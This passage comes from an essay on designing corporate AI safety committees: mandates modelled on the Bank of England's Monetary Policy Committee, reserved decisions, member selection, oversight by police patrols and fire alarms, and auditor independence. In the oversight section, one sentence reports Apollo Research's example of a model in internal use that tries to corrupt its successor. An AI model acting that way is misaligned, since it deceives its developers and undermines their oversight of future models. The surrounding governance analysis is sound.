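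A mandate's procedural requirements work in different ways. If the committee must give five working days' notice before it clears a model, the head of security has time to object, and the board can learn of a dispute before the release. If the committee must also consult the engineers who ran the failed tests, it can't later claim that nobody told it about the failures. And if it must answer each objection in writing, relying on a weak argument becomes more embarrassing.

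The burden of proof can matter more than all of these. Suppose the tests on three models out of ten are inconclusive. Those three are held back if the engineers must show that a model is safe, but go on sale if the committee must show that it is dangerous. The board can therefore change the outcome with the same members and evidence, without telling the committee what to do with any particular model.

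A committee can meet such requirements on paper by deciding first, then sending out the notice and writing reasons to fit. Someone outside the committee therefore needs to check its reasoning, as American courts do for agencies when they reject rules they find arbitrary. A board could ask the committee each year to name a decision that changed because of an objection. If the committee can't name one after two years of objections, the consultation is probably a formality, though the objections may simply have been poor.

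Even sincere consultation may favour the wrong people. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the deck-stacking idea on a reform of what Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency in charge had to publish its plans and take comments. It responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to help. The study covers only one reform, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. But a company could easily see the same pattern, since a product team whose launch date is at risk has a strong reason to send the longest comments. A board that wants a particular view to count should require the committee to seek it out, because an open invitation mostly draws comments from people who already have a grievance.

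### The Monetary Policy Committee

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has worked under a public mandate since 1997, when the government gave the Bank power to set interest rates. Its nine members set Bank Rate, the interest rate that influences borrowing costs across the economy. By law, they must aim first for price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy.

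The UK government defines the goal for the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit Budget 2025* (2025) explains that the Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to specify at least once a year what price stability means and what the government's economic policy is. In October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, kept the target at 2 percent consumer price inflation, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England’s 2% inflation target* (2026). The target is symmetric, so 1 percent is as much of a miss as 3 percent. This matters if committee members dislike inflation more than the government does, because they might otherwise aim below 2 percent to be safe.

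The committee chooses how to reach the target. The Bank reads its mandate as allowing "almost complete discretion" when inflation is near the target and shocks are small. But the committee is not entirely free in its use of instruments, because bond purchases go through a special facility, which the Chancellor confirms in the yearly letter will stay in place. Reeves (2024) did so for 2025–26 in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*.

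If inflation moves more than one percentage point from the target in either direction, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the letter has to cover:

- the outlook for inflation and why it left the target
- what the committee is doing about it
- how long the committee thinks the return to target should take
- what trade-off it has made between steadier inflation and steadier output
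- how all this meets the government's objectives

The Governor writes again after three months if inflation is still outside the range. The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the next MPC meeting, so that the members have time to agree on a response. The letter can therefore be out of date when it appears. Inflation of 3.6 percent in October 2025 led to a letter on December 18, a day after statisticians had put the November figure at 3.2 percent.

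The Bank also publishes each member's vote, so anyone can see which members were responsible for a decision. In July 2026, the committee held Bank Rate at 3.75 percent by six votes to three, as ABC Money's *Bank of England raises Bank Rate to 4%* (2026) reported. In November it voted eight to one to raise the rate to 4 percent. The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023* identified the dissenter as Catherine Mann, who wanted 4.25 percent and said in the minutes that she feared a loss of confidence in the Bank.

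Section 19 of the 1998 Act gives the Treasury a reserve power to direct the Bank on monetary policy, after consulting the Governor, if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. An order using this power lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government used the power in its first twenty-five years. It is much better designed than a vague right to intervene, because a Chancellor who used it would soon have to defend the decision publicly.

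The committee's record is mixed. Inflation has averaged 2.5 percent since independence, against 7.3 percent from 1967 to 1997, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), which announced a parliamentary inquiry. The comparison overstates the benefit of independence, because the earlier period includes the oil shocks of the 1970s and Britain had already adopted an inflation target in 1992. Results have been much worse since 2021, with inflation peaking at 11.1 percent in October 2022. Daily Sabah's *UK inflation hits 1-year high but markets trim rate hike bets* reported that inflation was 3.6 percent in October 2026 and that the Bank expected nearly 5 percent in the second quarter of 2027. On the Bank's forecasts, average inflation will exceed the target every year from 2021 to 2027, according to UA.News' *Bank of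 England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review*.

The letters show how hard it is to predict how often a trigger will be met. In 1998, the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be far enough from the target to require a letter 40 to 60 percent of the time. The first letter took ten years to arrive, as ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026) recounts. The Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (September 2026) was at least the fifth since June 2025.

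The Chancellor's replies to the Governor's letters are polite. In HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), dated the same day as the Governor's April letter, the Chancellor acknowledged the Bank's projections. In HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025), the reply to the December letter, the Chancellor welcomed the Bank's judgement that underlying price pressures were easing. The Governor faces harder questions elsewhere, for instance when the Treasury Committee questions him and his deputy, as it did in November 2026.

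Critics want more than explanations. Castañeda and Romero, in *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability*, ask who is responsible for the 2022 inflation peak, given that the Bank's central forecast a year earlier had inflation peaking at 4 to 5 percent. An opinion article in City A.M., *It's time to revisit Bank of England independence*, calls for penalties for collective failure, possibly including the removal of the Governor or other members. But missing the target is weak evidence of a bad decision. A war can push up energy prices whatever the committee does, and members who feared dismissal might try to bring inflation down in time by raising rates too sharply.

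The letters make the committee commit itself in writing. In April 2026, the Bank projected inflation of 3.3 percent for the third quarter, and anyone could later compare that with the 3.5 percent recorded in September. This helps in judging the committee, but in Bovens's terms the letters supply only the explanation. Ministers and parliament have to do the questioning and impose any consequences.

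A single number also makes the ranking of goals workable. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which tries to prevent financial crises, must put stability first and support growth "subject to that", according to The Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026). But it has no equivalent of the 2 percent target. In evidence on the UK Parliament website, Professor David Aikman called the inflation target "crystal clear" and the stability goal open to interpretation. He worried that a growing list of secondary objectives could divert the Bank's attention. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) asks the committee to help with international competitiveness, bank capital rules and access to home ownership, among other things.

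The MPC's members can tell when they have met their first goal and may turn to the second. If a mandate says only "stability first" or "safety first", a cautious member can always argue that there is more to do, while a bolder one can say that the first goal is already met. A board that ranks safety first therefore needs to state how much safety is enough, even if the level is hard to choose.

The MPC's yearly mandate is unusual, since other countries review theirs perhaps every five years. A yearly letter that mostly repeats the last one is a light check. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 2nd May 2024*, 2024), a speaker said the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's recommendations included pruning the Bank's remit and having parliament review it every five years. A company could combine a short yearly check with a less frequent, thorough review, though five years is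 too long for rules about AI models.

### Which decisions to reserve

A board could reserve every important decision, but reviewing decisions takes time and delays them. A simple rule compares the cost with the benefit. Let p be the probability that the committee makes an error, q the chance that a review catches it, S the stake (the loss that catching the error would avoid), and c the cost of the review. The board should reserve a kind of decision when

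p × q × S > c

Suppose the committee errs in 2 percent of its decisions, a board review would catch half of those errors, and each review costs $10,000 in time and delay. Reviews then prevent one error per hundred decisions, so on average each is worth 1 percent of the amount at stake. The board should therefore review only decisions with more than $1 million at stake.

The board will usually be guessing at all four numbers. If the error rate is somewhere from 1 to 4 percent and the chance of catching an error is from 25 to 75 percent, the threshold could be as low as 333 units or as high as 4,000. The board can still use this range to reserve decisions with stakes above 4,000, leave those below 333 to the committee, and review a random sample of the rest until it has better estimates.

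Better estimates take time, however. If the board examines twenty decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A company that releases eight models a year can't show from its own record that its committee errs only 2 percent of the time.

A board can also be misled if it estimates the typical stake instead of the average. Suppose nine errors in ten would each lose 500 units and the tenth would lose 20,000. The typical stake is below the threshold of 1,000, but the average is 2,450, so the board should reserve the decision for itself. For AI models, rare, very large losses may make up most of the average, and these are the hardest to estimate.

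The rule also leaves out the harm a board does when it reverses a correct decision. With the numbers above, if the board wrongly reverses just over one in a hundred of the committee's correct decisions, and each reversal does as much harm as a committee error, reviewing has no net benefit, however much is at stake. This is a serious problem for a board that knows less than its committee. But if a wrongful reversal does only a tenth as much harm, the board can wrongly reverse about one in ten correct decisions before the benefit disappears. Reserving decisions for the board therefore makes most sense where the committee's mistake would be irreversible and the board's would only cause a delay.

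Some decisions also belong with the board because the committee's expertise gives it little advantage in making them. Whether to sell models to armed forces, for example, depends on what kind of company the owners want, which test results can't settle.

### A specimen mandate

The board of the invented company could adopt the following mandate for its safety committee of three directors. The numbers are illustrative, and the notes under each clause explain the choices.

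> **1. Purpose.** The committee decides whether the company may release a model. It prevents releases that would give anyone substantial new help in causing deaths or large-scale damage.

"May release" means the committee can stop a release but can't order one. The clause describes the harm without listing its causes, so it covers dangers nobody has thought of yet.

> **2. Ranked goals.** The committee first keeps each model's risk below the limit in Annex A. Among the options that meet the limit, it chooses the one that delays release least.

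Annex A serves the same purpose as the 2 percent target. Choosing the limit will be the hardest part of writing the mandate, and the board should do it before there is a particular model to argue about.

> **3. Powers.** The committee may hold a release, attach conditions to it, suspend a model already on sale, question any employee, and spend up to $2 million a year on outside tests. It may not pass these powers to a subcommittee.

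Without the last sentence, Delaware law would let the committee hand the decision to one of its members. The board must also write into the chief executive's mandate that she can't release a model without clearance.

> **4. Prohibitions.** The committee may not clear a model after less than 30 days of testing, or rely only on tests by the team that built it. It may not leave the board unaware of any actual or expected breach of this mandate.

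The committee can set a stricter requirement than the 30-day minimum. The final sentence adapts Oakland Community College's rule and also applies between scheduled reports.

> **5. Reserved matters.** Only the board may decide to sell models to armed forces or to publish a model's weights.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once the company publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, so the stakes are high and a review is useful only before publication.

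> **6. Escalation.** The committee tells every director within 24 hours if a model exceeds the hacking score in Annex B, or if a model on sale contributes to a serious incident. After holding a model for 60 days, it gives the board written reasons. The board may end the hold only by votes at two meetings at least two weeks apart.

The 24-hour triggers require the committee to report, but the committee still makes the decision. Before setting the score, the board should apply it to the last two years' models and count the alerts. If every model would have caused one, the score is too low for the directors to learn anything from an alert.

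> **7. Absence.** If two members cannot meet within six hours, the chair of the board may suspend a model on sale until they can.

This covers the Saturday emergency. The chair can suspend a model but can't clear one, so a missing committee never makes a release easier.

> **8. Procedure.** Five working days before clearing a model, the committee notifies the heads of security and product and asks the engineers who ran the tests for objections. It answers each objection in writing. If the evidence is inconclusive, the committee holds the model.

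The committee has to approach the engineers itself, because they may not volunteer an objection to a release their managers want. The burden of proof in the clause's last sentence will probably affect more releases than the rest of the clause.

> **9. Reporting.** After each decision, the committee sends the board a two-page report giving each member's vote, the worst test result, the main objection, and how it interpreted any unclear words in this mandate.

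A fixed length protects the directors from the 400-page report, and asking for the worst result protects them from the word "passed".

> **10. Interpretation.** The committee's reading of this mandate, if reasonable, stands until the board changes the wording. A change does not undo earlier decisions.

This is Carver's principle. The second sentence stops the board from using a new definition to reverse a release decision it disliked.

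> **11. Review.** The board reviews this mandate every year and after any breach. Any change that loosens clause 4 or Annex A applies only to models whose testing begins at least six months after the change.

The board can tighten the rules at once, for instance after an accident. The six-month delay guards against the November problem.

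## Choosing the members, their terms and their staff

The specimen mandate leaves a lot to the judgment of the three people who apply it. They decide what counts as "substantial new help" in causing damage and how much weight to give an engineer's objection.

Appointing members is the easiest way for the board to control such judgments, because it does the work once and benefits in every decision. In Holmström's model, a committee that wants 20 days too much testing typically misses the right length by 20 days, and the best cap reduces that to 17. Choosing members who want only 10 days too much reduces it to 10, with no cap to enforce.

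Good members also need less watching. In the earlier example, if members err in 1 percent of their decisions instead of 2 percent, the stake that justifies a board review rises from $1 million to $2 million. When choosing members, a board will usually learn more from decisions a candidate has already made than from an interview, because candidates know what directors want to hear.

### Independence, expertise and access

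The board wants members who are independent of management, understand model testing, and can find out what is happening inside the company. Few people meet all three criteria. The head of the company's safety research understands the tests and hears informally what is happening inside the company, but the chief executive sets her salary. A professor of computer security understands the tests but sees only what the company sends him. A retired judge is independent but may need a year to learn which test results are cause for concern.

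Delaware's directors-only rule narrows the choice further, since an outsider has to join the board before joining the committee. Members can also become less independent over time. The professor gains access by spending time with the engineers, and after a few years some of them are his friends.

### Why experts usually have opinions

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) gives a reason why a board hoping to avoid bias will find few experts with no stake in the outcome. Its model has a legislature and an official who can serve for one period or two. Officials are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about pay, and the legislature can't tell which is which. Any official can learn the subject at some cost, but much of that knowledge is useless in other jobs. The legislature sees who has learned and then decides how much discretion to give. It can't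 pay a bonus for learning, and other employers pay better.

Slackers never acquire expertise, because they gain nothing from the effort, and they leave after the first period. Zealots may acquire it and stay, because knowledge and discretion together let them move policy towards what they want. The legislature accepts this if a biased but informed official serves it better than an ignorant one. It therefore gets either biased experts or no experts, unless the zealots happen to want exactly what it wants.

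The bargain fails and officials don't learn when there is little uncertainty for an expert to resolve, when learning takes too much effort, or when the pay is too far below what they could earn elsewhere. A legislature may also prefer uninformed officials with no discretion if the zealots' views are very far from its own. A zealot has less reason to stay when zealots are common, because a successor would probably do the work anyway.

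The model describes career officials, so it only loosely fits a committee of part-time directors. The professor learned computer security long before the board called him, because universities pay for that knowledge. But nobody else will pay him to learn how this company's engineers write up a failed test. The model is most relevant to knowledge specific to the company, which the committee's full-time staff will need even more than its members.

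A board that rejects every candidate with published opinions on AI risk will exclude many of the people who have studied it most. It would do better to find out which way each candidate leans and how far.

### Two advisers who disagree

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends Crawford and Sobel's model of advice to two advisers. Both advisers know the right answer, everyone knows each adviser's bias, and the second adviser hears the first before speaking.

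A second adviser who leans the same way as the first doesn't help. In one example from Krishna and Morgan, converted to days of testing, one adviser wants 2.5 days too many and the other wants 11 too many. The board is typically off by 9 days if it listens only to the less biased adviser, and by almost 16 days at best if it lets both influence the decision. Neither adviser has much reason to correct the other's exaggeration, so the board can believe less of what it hears.

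Advisers with opposite biases can keep each other honest. Suppose the head of product wants ten days fewer than the right number, and the head of security wants ten more. The head of product speaks first. The head of security can then agree, or name a number at least 20 days higher, which the board will adopt. If the right number is 50, the head of product says 50. The head of security would prefer 60, but she can get only 50 or at least 70, so she gains nothing by objecting. If the head of product says 45 instead, she names 65, which is much worse for him than 50.

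This threat stops working near the top of the scale, because the head of security can't ask for more than 100 days. When the right answer is above 80, the board learns only that it is above 80 and chooses 90. Still, the board's typical miss over all cases is less than 3 days, compared with almost 18 with one adviser and 9.3 with a committee deciding under the best cap. The published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the right answer in every case.

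The method fails if both advisers are extremists, which here means a bias of at least 50 days. Krishna and Morgan also assume that both advisers know everything relevant, but a real head of product and head of security each know only part of it. The specimen mandate requires the committee to notify both heads before it clears a model. The result still suggests that each head should also see the other's comments and have a chance to reply.

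A board can accommodate strong opinions more easily in advisers than in the member whose vote decides the outcome. When a committee of three sets the length of a test by majority vote, the middle member's preference wins. If one member wants a test that is 10 days too short, another 5 days too long and the most cautious 30 days too long, the test will be 5 days too long. The result would be the same if the most cautious member wanted it 60 days too long. A board can therefore appoint people with strong views on either side for their knowledge, provided that the middle member's views are close to its own.

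### Committees without insiders

A committee of independent members may also have less information. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, studied American corporate boards between 1996 and 2010. The share of directors' meetings that took place in committees made up entirely of outside directors, who don't work for the company, rose from 25 to 45 percent. The rise was partly due to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules, which followed accounting scandals at companies such as Enron.

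Adams and colleagues started from the theory that having a vote on a committee affects what executives tell it. An executive with a vote can share bad news and still help decide what to do about it, while one who attends only as a guest can influence the decision only by choosing what to tell the members.

Adams and colleagues measured how much authority outsider-only committees had, using software that parsed the grammar of company filings and counted the meetings of each board and committee. They based a second measure on the filings' descriptions of who was responsible for what. A 2016 draft of their study covered more than 30,000 company-years and left out financial firms and utilities.

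The researchers then examined directors' purchases of their own company's shares. Where outsider-only committees did more of the work, investors reacted less favourably to purchases by outside directors, and those purchases later performed worse. In the 2016 draft, purchases by inside directors showed the opposite pattern, which makes it harder to attribute the result to poor company performance.

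Decisions seemed to suffer too. When the meetings measure was one standard deviation higher, the market's reaction to a company's acquisition announcement was 0.72 percent worse. Adams and colleagues also estimated how much an increase as large as the one around Sarbanes-Oxley would lower Tobin's q, a common measure of company value relative to assets. The estimate was 2.49 percent using the meetings measure but only 0.45 percent using the responsibilities measure, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

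The study is weak evidence against an independent safety committee. Nobody assigned committees to companies at random, and although the researchers used statistical methods to allow for this, a company may hold more committee meetings because it is already in trouble. Share prices also leave out most harm to outsiders, so a committee that does its job by stopping a profitable but dangerous release may lower the company's value. Adams and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to accept somewhat lower company values in return for fewer corporate failures.

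There also isn't enough data to show that mixed committees would do better. Tumarkin told UNSW BusinessThink, in *Do board committees hinder decision-making?*, that little information about them exists because regulations rule them out in most cases. A board that wants an independent committee can still let only outsiders vote and have them question several insiders with different interests, so that no one executive controls what the members learn.

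### Why committees hide disagreement

Once the committee has its information, the board needs to know whether the members agreed about it. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On committees of experts*, found that members who care about their reputations tend to show a united front. In their model, each member has some private information about a project and wants both a good decision and a reputation for being well informed.

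Well-informed people who look at the same facts tend to agree, so a visible split makes every member look less well informed. Suppose each member is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If an outsider who never learns the right answer sees two members agree, the chance that each is an expert rises from 50 to 60 percent. If they disagree, it falls to 33 percent. Both therefore look more expert if they settle the argument in private. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post, quotes John Beatty's similar suggestion that scientific committees mask their disagreements partly to protect their status as experts.

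Members' concern for their reputation can distort the decision as well as the report. Visser and Swank found that this concern makes the unconventional choice more attractive, because a committee that defies expectations seems to have strong evidence. If everybody expects a release, holding the model back may make the members look more competent. Members also manipulate information and vote strategically if their preferences are very different from those of the member with the decisive vote. If any one member can block a release, the most cautious member has the decisive vote, and the other two have a reason to play down a worrying test.

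Publishing everything doesn't solve the problem. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) argue that experts who must publish word-for-word transcripts will hold the real discussion beforehand, in private. They look for evidence in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. But the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes split votes, so a united front isn't inevitable. A split vote probably does less damage to members' reputations when everyone expects some dissent.

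Nobody finds out whether a safety committee was right to hold back a model, either, because the model never gets the chance to cause harm. In *Committees As Active Audiences*, Swank and Visser (2018) study committees in this position, whose members can still gain or lose standing with their colleagues. A member who gives way to the others may be protecting that standing.

The board could ask each member to write down a provisional vote and the main reason for it before the meeting, and send both to the board's secretary. Any member should also be able to send the board a minority report without the chair's consent. The board should get the votes at once, even if the public gets them later or not at all.

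Members can still agree by phone before they write anything, and a board can discourage dissent by not reappointing a lone dissenter. A long run of unanimous votes is therefore a warning sign. If honest members would split on one case in five, twenty unanimous decisions in a row would happen about 1 percent of the time.

### Legal form and membership

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sorts the design choices for companies that develop AI under five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it needs. The specimen mandate already covers responsibilities and decisions. Legal structure and membership have to be chosen together, because the structure limits who can join.

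| Legal structure | Who can join | Source of its power | How others can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of the board | In Delaware, directors only | A board resolution or the bylaws | The board repeals the resolution or adds compliant members |
| Panel of outside experts | Anyone the company invites | A contract, or a limit in the chief executive's mandate | Managers stop sending it difficult cases |
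| Separate trust that elects directors | Anyone its founding documents allow | The company's charter | The directors it elects come to depend on management |

Since 2023, practice has moved beyond purely advisory ethics boards. Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect some of its directors, and the White House accord calls for an independent board committee. Boards that carry out the accord still have to choose and protect the committee's members.

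### Terms, removal and pay

Secure tenure gives members time to use what they learn. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a zealot is willing to put more effort into becoming an expert when the chance of keeping the job is higher. Suppose a new member needs 100 unpaid hours to learn how the company's tests work, and thinks the influence this brings is worth 60 hours of work for each year on the committee. One year isn't enough to justify the effort. If a second year is possible, learning is worthwhile only if the chance of staying is above two thirds.

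This conflicts with the earlier advice that a board delegating for expertise should make it easy to change the members. Easy removal does little harm if members arrive with the knowledge they need, but it discourages them from learning if they have to acquire most of that knowledge on the job. A fixed term of perhaps four years, ending in a full review, is a reasonable compromise, and staggered terms prevent the board from replacing everyone at once. Hoping for reappointment can still make a member timid in the last year, so a board that mainly wants to restrain itself should prefer a single longer term.

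Removal *for cause* means the board can dismiss a member mid-term only for listed reasons, such as neglect or an undisclosed payment, and not for disagreeing with the board. A hostile board can stretch a vague reason like "failure to cooperate", so dismissal should require written findings from a lawyer who doesn't otherwise work for the company. The board can also get around the rule by adding two friendly members to a committee of three, so the mandate should fix the number of seats. Any change to that number or to the removal rule should take effect only after six months.

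In Gailmard and Patty's model, low pay drives experts away, but pay that beats every outside offer also keeps the slackers, who still don't acquire expertise. A large fee can also make a member afraid of losing the seat. A flat fee set for the whole term at least prevents the board from cutting a member's pay after an unwelcome hold. Shares are worse than cash because they give a member a financial interest in launching on time. If an on-time launch would add $200,000 to a member's holding, a fee of $100,000 does little to balance it. Managers can also reward a member indirectly, with a grant to the professor's laboratory or a promise of consulting work, so the ban on other payments should cover payments to members' employers and last for two years after the term.

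### Conflicts of interest and overlap

A conflict rule should distinguish a financial interest from an opinion. The professor should stay out of a decision about a model that uses software from a firm he owns, but having once written that companies release models too early shouldn't disqualify him. Without this distinction, managers can disqualify the strictest member by quoting an old article. Members can also easily get around a disclosure rule if they report their interests only to a chair who is their friend, so the whole board should see the register.

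If a conflict of interest forces one member of a three-person committee to step aside, the other two may deadlock. The board should name a substitute in advance, because otherwise it can choose one after learning how the other two will vote.

Overlap, meaning membership of two bodies at once, gives members access but creates a conflict of interest, because they may have to judge their own work. In a company with seven directors, the three on the safety committee need only one ally to defeat a motion criticizing the committee. They should answer questions when the board reviews the committee, then leave before the vote. The same problem arises between whole boards, as at OpenAI, where the nonprofit and the company it oversees have shared directors. Requiring the two bodies to have different members helps only if the new members don't owe their seats to the old ones.

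### Staff, budget and outside advice

Three part-time directors can't read every test log, so whoever summarizes the logs has a lot of influence over the committee. If the summaries come from the product team, the committee may be independent in name only. Two analysts who work only for the committee would help, if the committee hires them, sets their pay and reviews their work. Managers can still weaken this arrangement by delaying the analysts' access to data, borrowing the analysts for a launch, or making it clear that nobody who worked for the committee gets promoted afterwards.

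Gailmard and Patty's argument also applies to these analysts. Much of what the analysts learn will be useful only in this company, and those who care about safety are the most likely to make the effort to learn it. If the committee never acts on their findings, the best of them will have little reason to stay.

The specimen mandate gives the committee $2 million a year for outside tests. A board that sets this amount every January can punish the committee for last year's decisions by cutting its budget, without dismissing anyone. The board should instead fix the budget for several years and let the committee carry over what it doesn't spend. The committee should also be able to spend the money without the chief financial officer's signature. Otherwise, a manager could block an awkward test by not processing the paperwork.

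The right to hire outside lawyers and experts matters most when the committee and management disagree about what the rules allow. The company's usual law firm may earn $5 million a year from management and $100,000 from the committee, so the committee should treat its advice with some suspicion. The committee should choose firms that have had no other income from the company for three years and avoid relying on a shortlist from managers. Outside testers need access agreements before a dispute begins, because an expert who spends six weeks negotiating access will usually be too late to test before the launch.

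## Getting information without taking over the committee's work

A safety committee with its own analysts and a protected budget can find out what is happening inside the company, but the board still needs to know what is happening inside the committee. Reading every file would duplicate the committee's work. If the directors wait for a complaint instead, someone may already be in the hospital by the time they learn of a problem.

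### Police patrols and fire alarms

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named two approaches to oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In *police-patrol* oversight, a legislature inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it gives citizens and organised groups the means to examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it inspects little itself.

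Scholars at the time accused Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had mostly chosen alarms over patrols, and for good reasons. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that hurt nobody, and they miss many harmful ones because they see only a sample. With alarms, the people affected do the searching at their own expense, and legislators get the credit for fixing the problem. Complaints also help settle what a vague statute means by showing which breaches voters care about. However, this argument is about incentives, and McCubbins and Schwartz did not measure which method catches more problems.

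Alarms also make it easier for a board to stay out of the committee's work. A director who follows up a complaint has a specific question and some sign that something went wrong, so he or she is less tempted to go through everything else.

But an alarm works only if somebody can see the harm. People who live beside a river notice when a factory pollutes it, but patients in the hospital can't tell that an AI model helped the attackers, let alone that the committee accepted a weak test in March. Some dangers also arise before a model has any customers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). One of its examples is a model that, while still in internal use, tries to corrupt its successor.

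People who see harm may be afraid to report it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for more openness and better protection for whistleblowers. Several OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). As Sherry explained in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, confidentiality agreements meant people who spoke out risked losing equity they had already earned.

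When a board hears no complaints, it can't tell a well-run committee from one whose mistakes are invisible or whose staff are afraid to speak up. Both problems are likely enough at an AI developer that the board also needs to make some regular checks of its own.

### Building a reporting system

The board of the invented company can combine patrols and alarms in five steps, each of which covers a gap in the ones before.

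The specimen mandate already requires two pages after each decision. The board should add a one-page quarterly report that gives the same figures in the same order: models cleared, models held, average days of testing, dissenting votes, waived tests, and overdue fixes. A fixed list prevents the committee from choosing only flattering numbers. If the average test falls from 48 days to 31 in a year and nobody has changed the rules, the directors can ask why without opening any files. The report's weakness is that the committee writes it.

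**Escalation triggers.** Under the mandate, the board must hear within 24 hours if a model exceeds a set score on a hacking test. If the alert has to go through the committee's chair, a chair who wants to avoid an argument can hold it back by calling the score provisional. The analyst who records the score should therefore alert the board's secretary and the committee at the same time. The board should also look at near misses. If the limit is 70 and four models in a row score 68 or 69, it should ask how many times the engineers ran the test. Even a well-run trigger catches only the dangers that the board foresaw.

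**A random sample of decisions, read in full.** The sample lets the board find problems that nobody thought to report. If a share p of the committee's decisions is faulty, and the board draws n files at random from a large pile, the chance of drawing at least one faulty file is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the committee's decisions are faulty, a random sample of 20 files has a 64 percent chance of including at least one faulty decision. The board would need to sample 59 files to raise that chance to 95 percent.

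| Share of decisions that are faulty | Chance that 20 files include one | Files needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

The figures in the last column are roughly 3 divided by the share of faulty decisions. A small sample therefore detects frequent faults more reliably than rare ones. The table assumes that the reader recognises every fault. If the reader notices only half of them, the chance of finding one in twenty files at a 5 percent fault rate drops from 64 to 40 percent, and the board needs 119 files instead of 59.

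A company with eight releases a year has too few release decisions for a sample of 59. If one of the eight is faulty, a board that reads two at random will find it one time in four, and even a board that reads seven can miss it. The board should therefore take most of its sample from the hundreds of smaller decisions behind the releases, such as waived tests, repeated tests and closed incident reports. Reading twenty files a year at two hours each takes 40 hours, or ten hours for each of the four directors who aren't on the committee.

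The board has to draw files at random, or the committee members can guess which ones it will pick. It can still draw more heavily from some groups than others. For example, it could read one in three of the files on which members disagreed and one in thirty of the rest. The secretary should store a copy of each file on the day of the decision, so that nobody can improve it once the board has drawn it.

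Engineers who work below the committee need a direct way to tell a director who isn't on it what they know, because some of it never reaches a file. The 2024 letter asked for a process of this kind, with anonymity that staff could verify. Such anonymity is hard to provide in a small team, because if three engineers ran a test, a complaint about the test must have come from one of them. The director can give them some protection by talking privately to everyone who worked on a sampled file, whether or not anyone has complained, so that a private conversation doesn't single anyone out.

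The director should use the line to collect information and ask the committee questions. Telling an engineer to rerun a test would be taking over the committee's work. The board should also check that the line works, for example by having the secretary send a dummy complaint and timing the response.

Once a year, an outside auditor checks the other four steps. The auditor examines whether the quarterly figures match the test logs, whether every score above the limit produced an alert, whether the stored files were complete, and what happened to the complaints. The auditor reports directly to the board, because the committee could soften an audit of its own work before passing it on.

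The directors can do all of this without making any of the committee's decisions.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can be formally independent and still depend on the goodwill of those it audits. The best evidence of this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

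Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half of these, selected at random, got a new system with several parts:

- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who came to them by random assignment.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
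- Independent technicians repeated the measurements for a random fifth of the audits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The other plants kept the old system, and their auditors reported that 7 percent of them exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). In the repeat measurements, 59 percent did. The false readings tended to be just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because the owners could no longer expect a favorable report.

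Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. Also, a second technician can remeasure a chimney and get nearly the same number, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe. So repeat checks on a safety audit would have to focus on facts, such as whether a test took place and what score it produced.

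A single company can copy some of the design. The board could approve five audit firms and choose one by lot for a three-year term at a fixed fee, then pay another of the five to repeat 20% of the checks. A common pool is harder to set up because several companies have to agree to pay into it, or a regulator has to make them.

### What Delaware courts require

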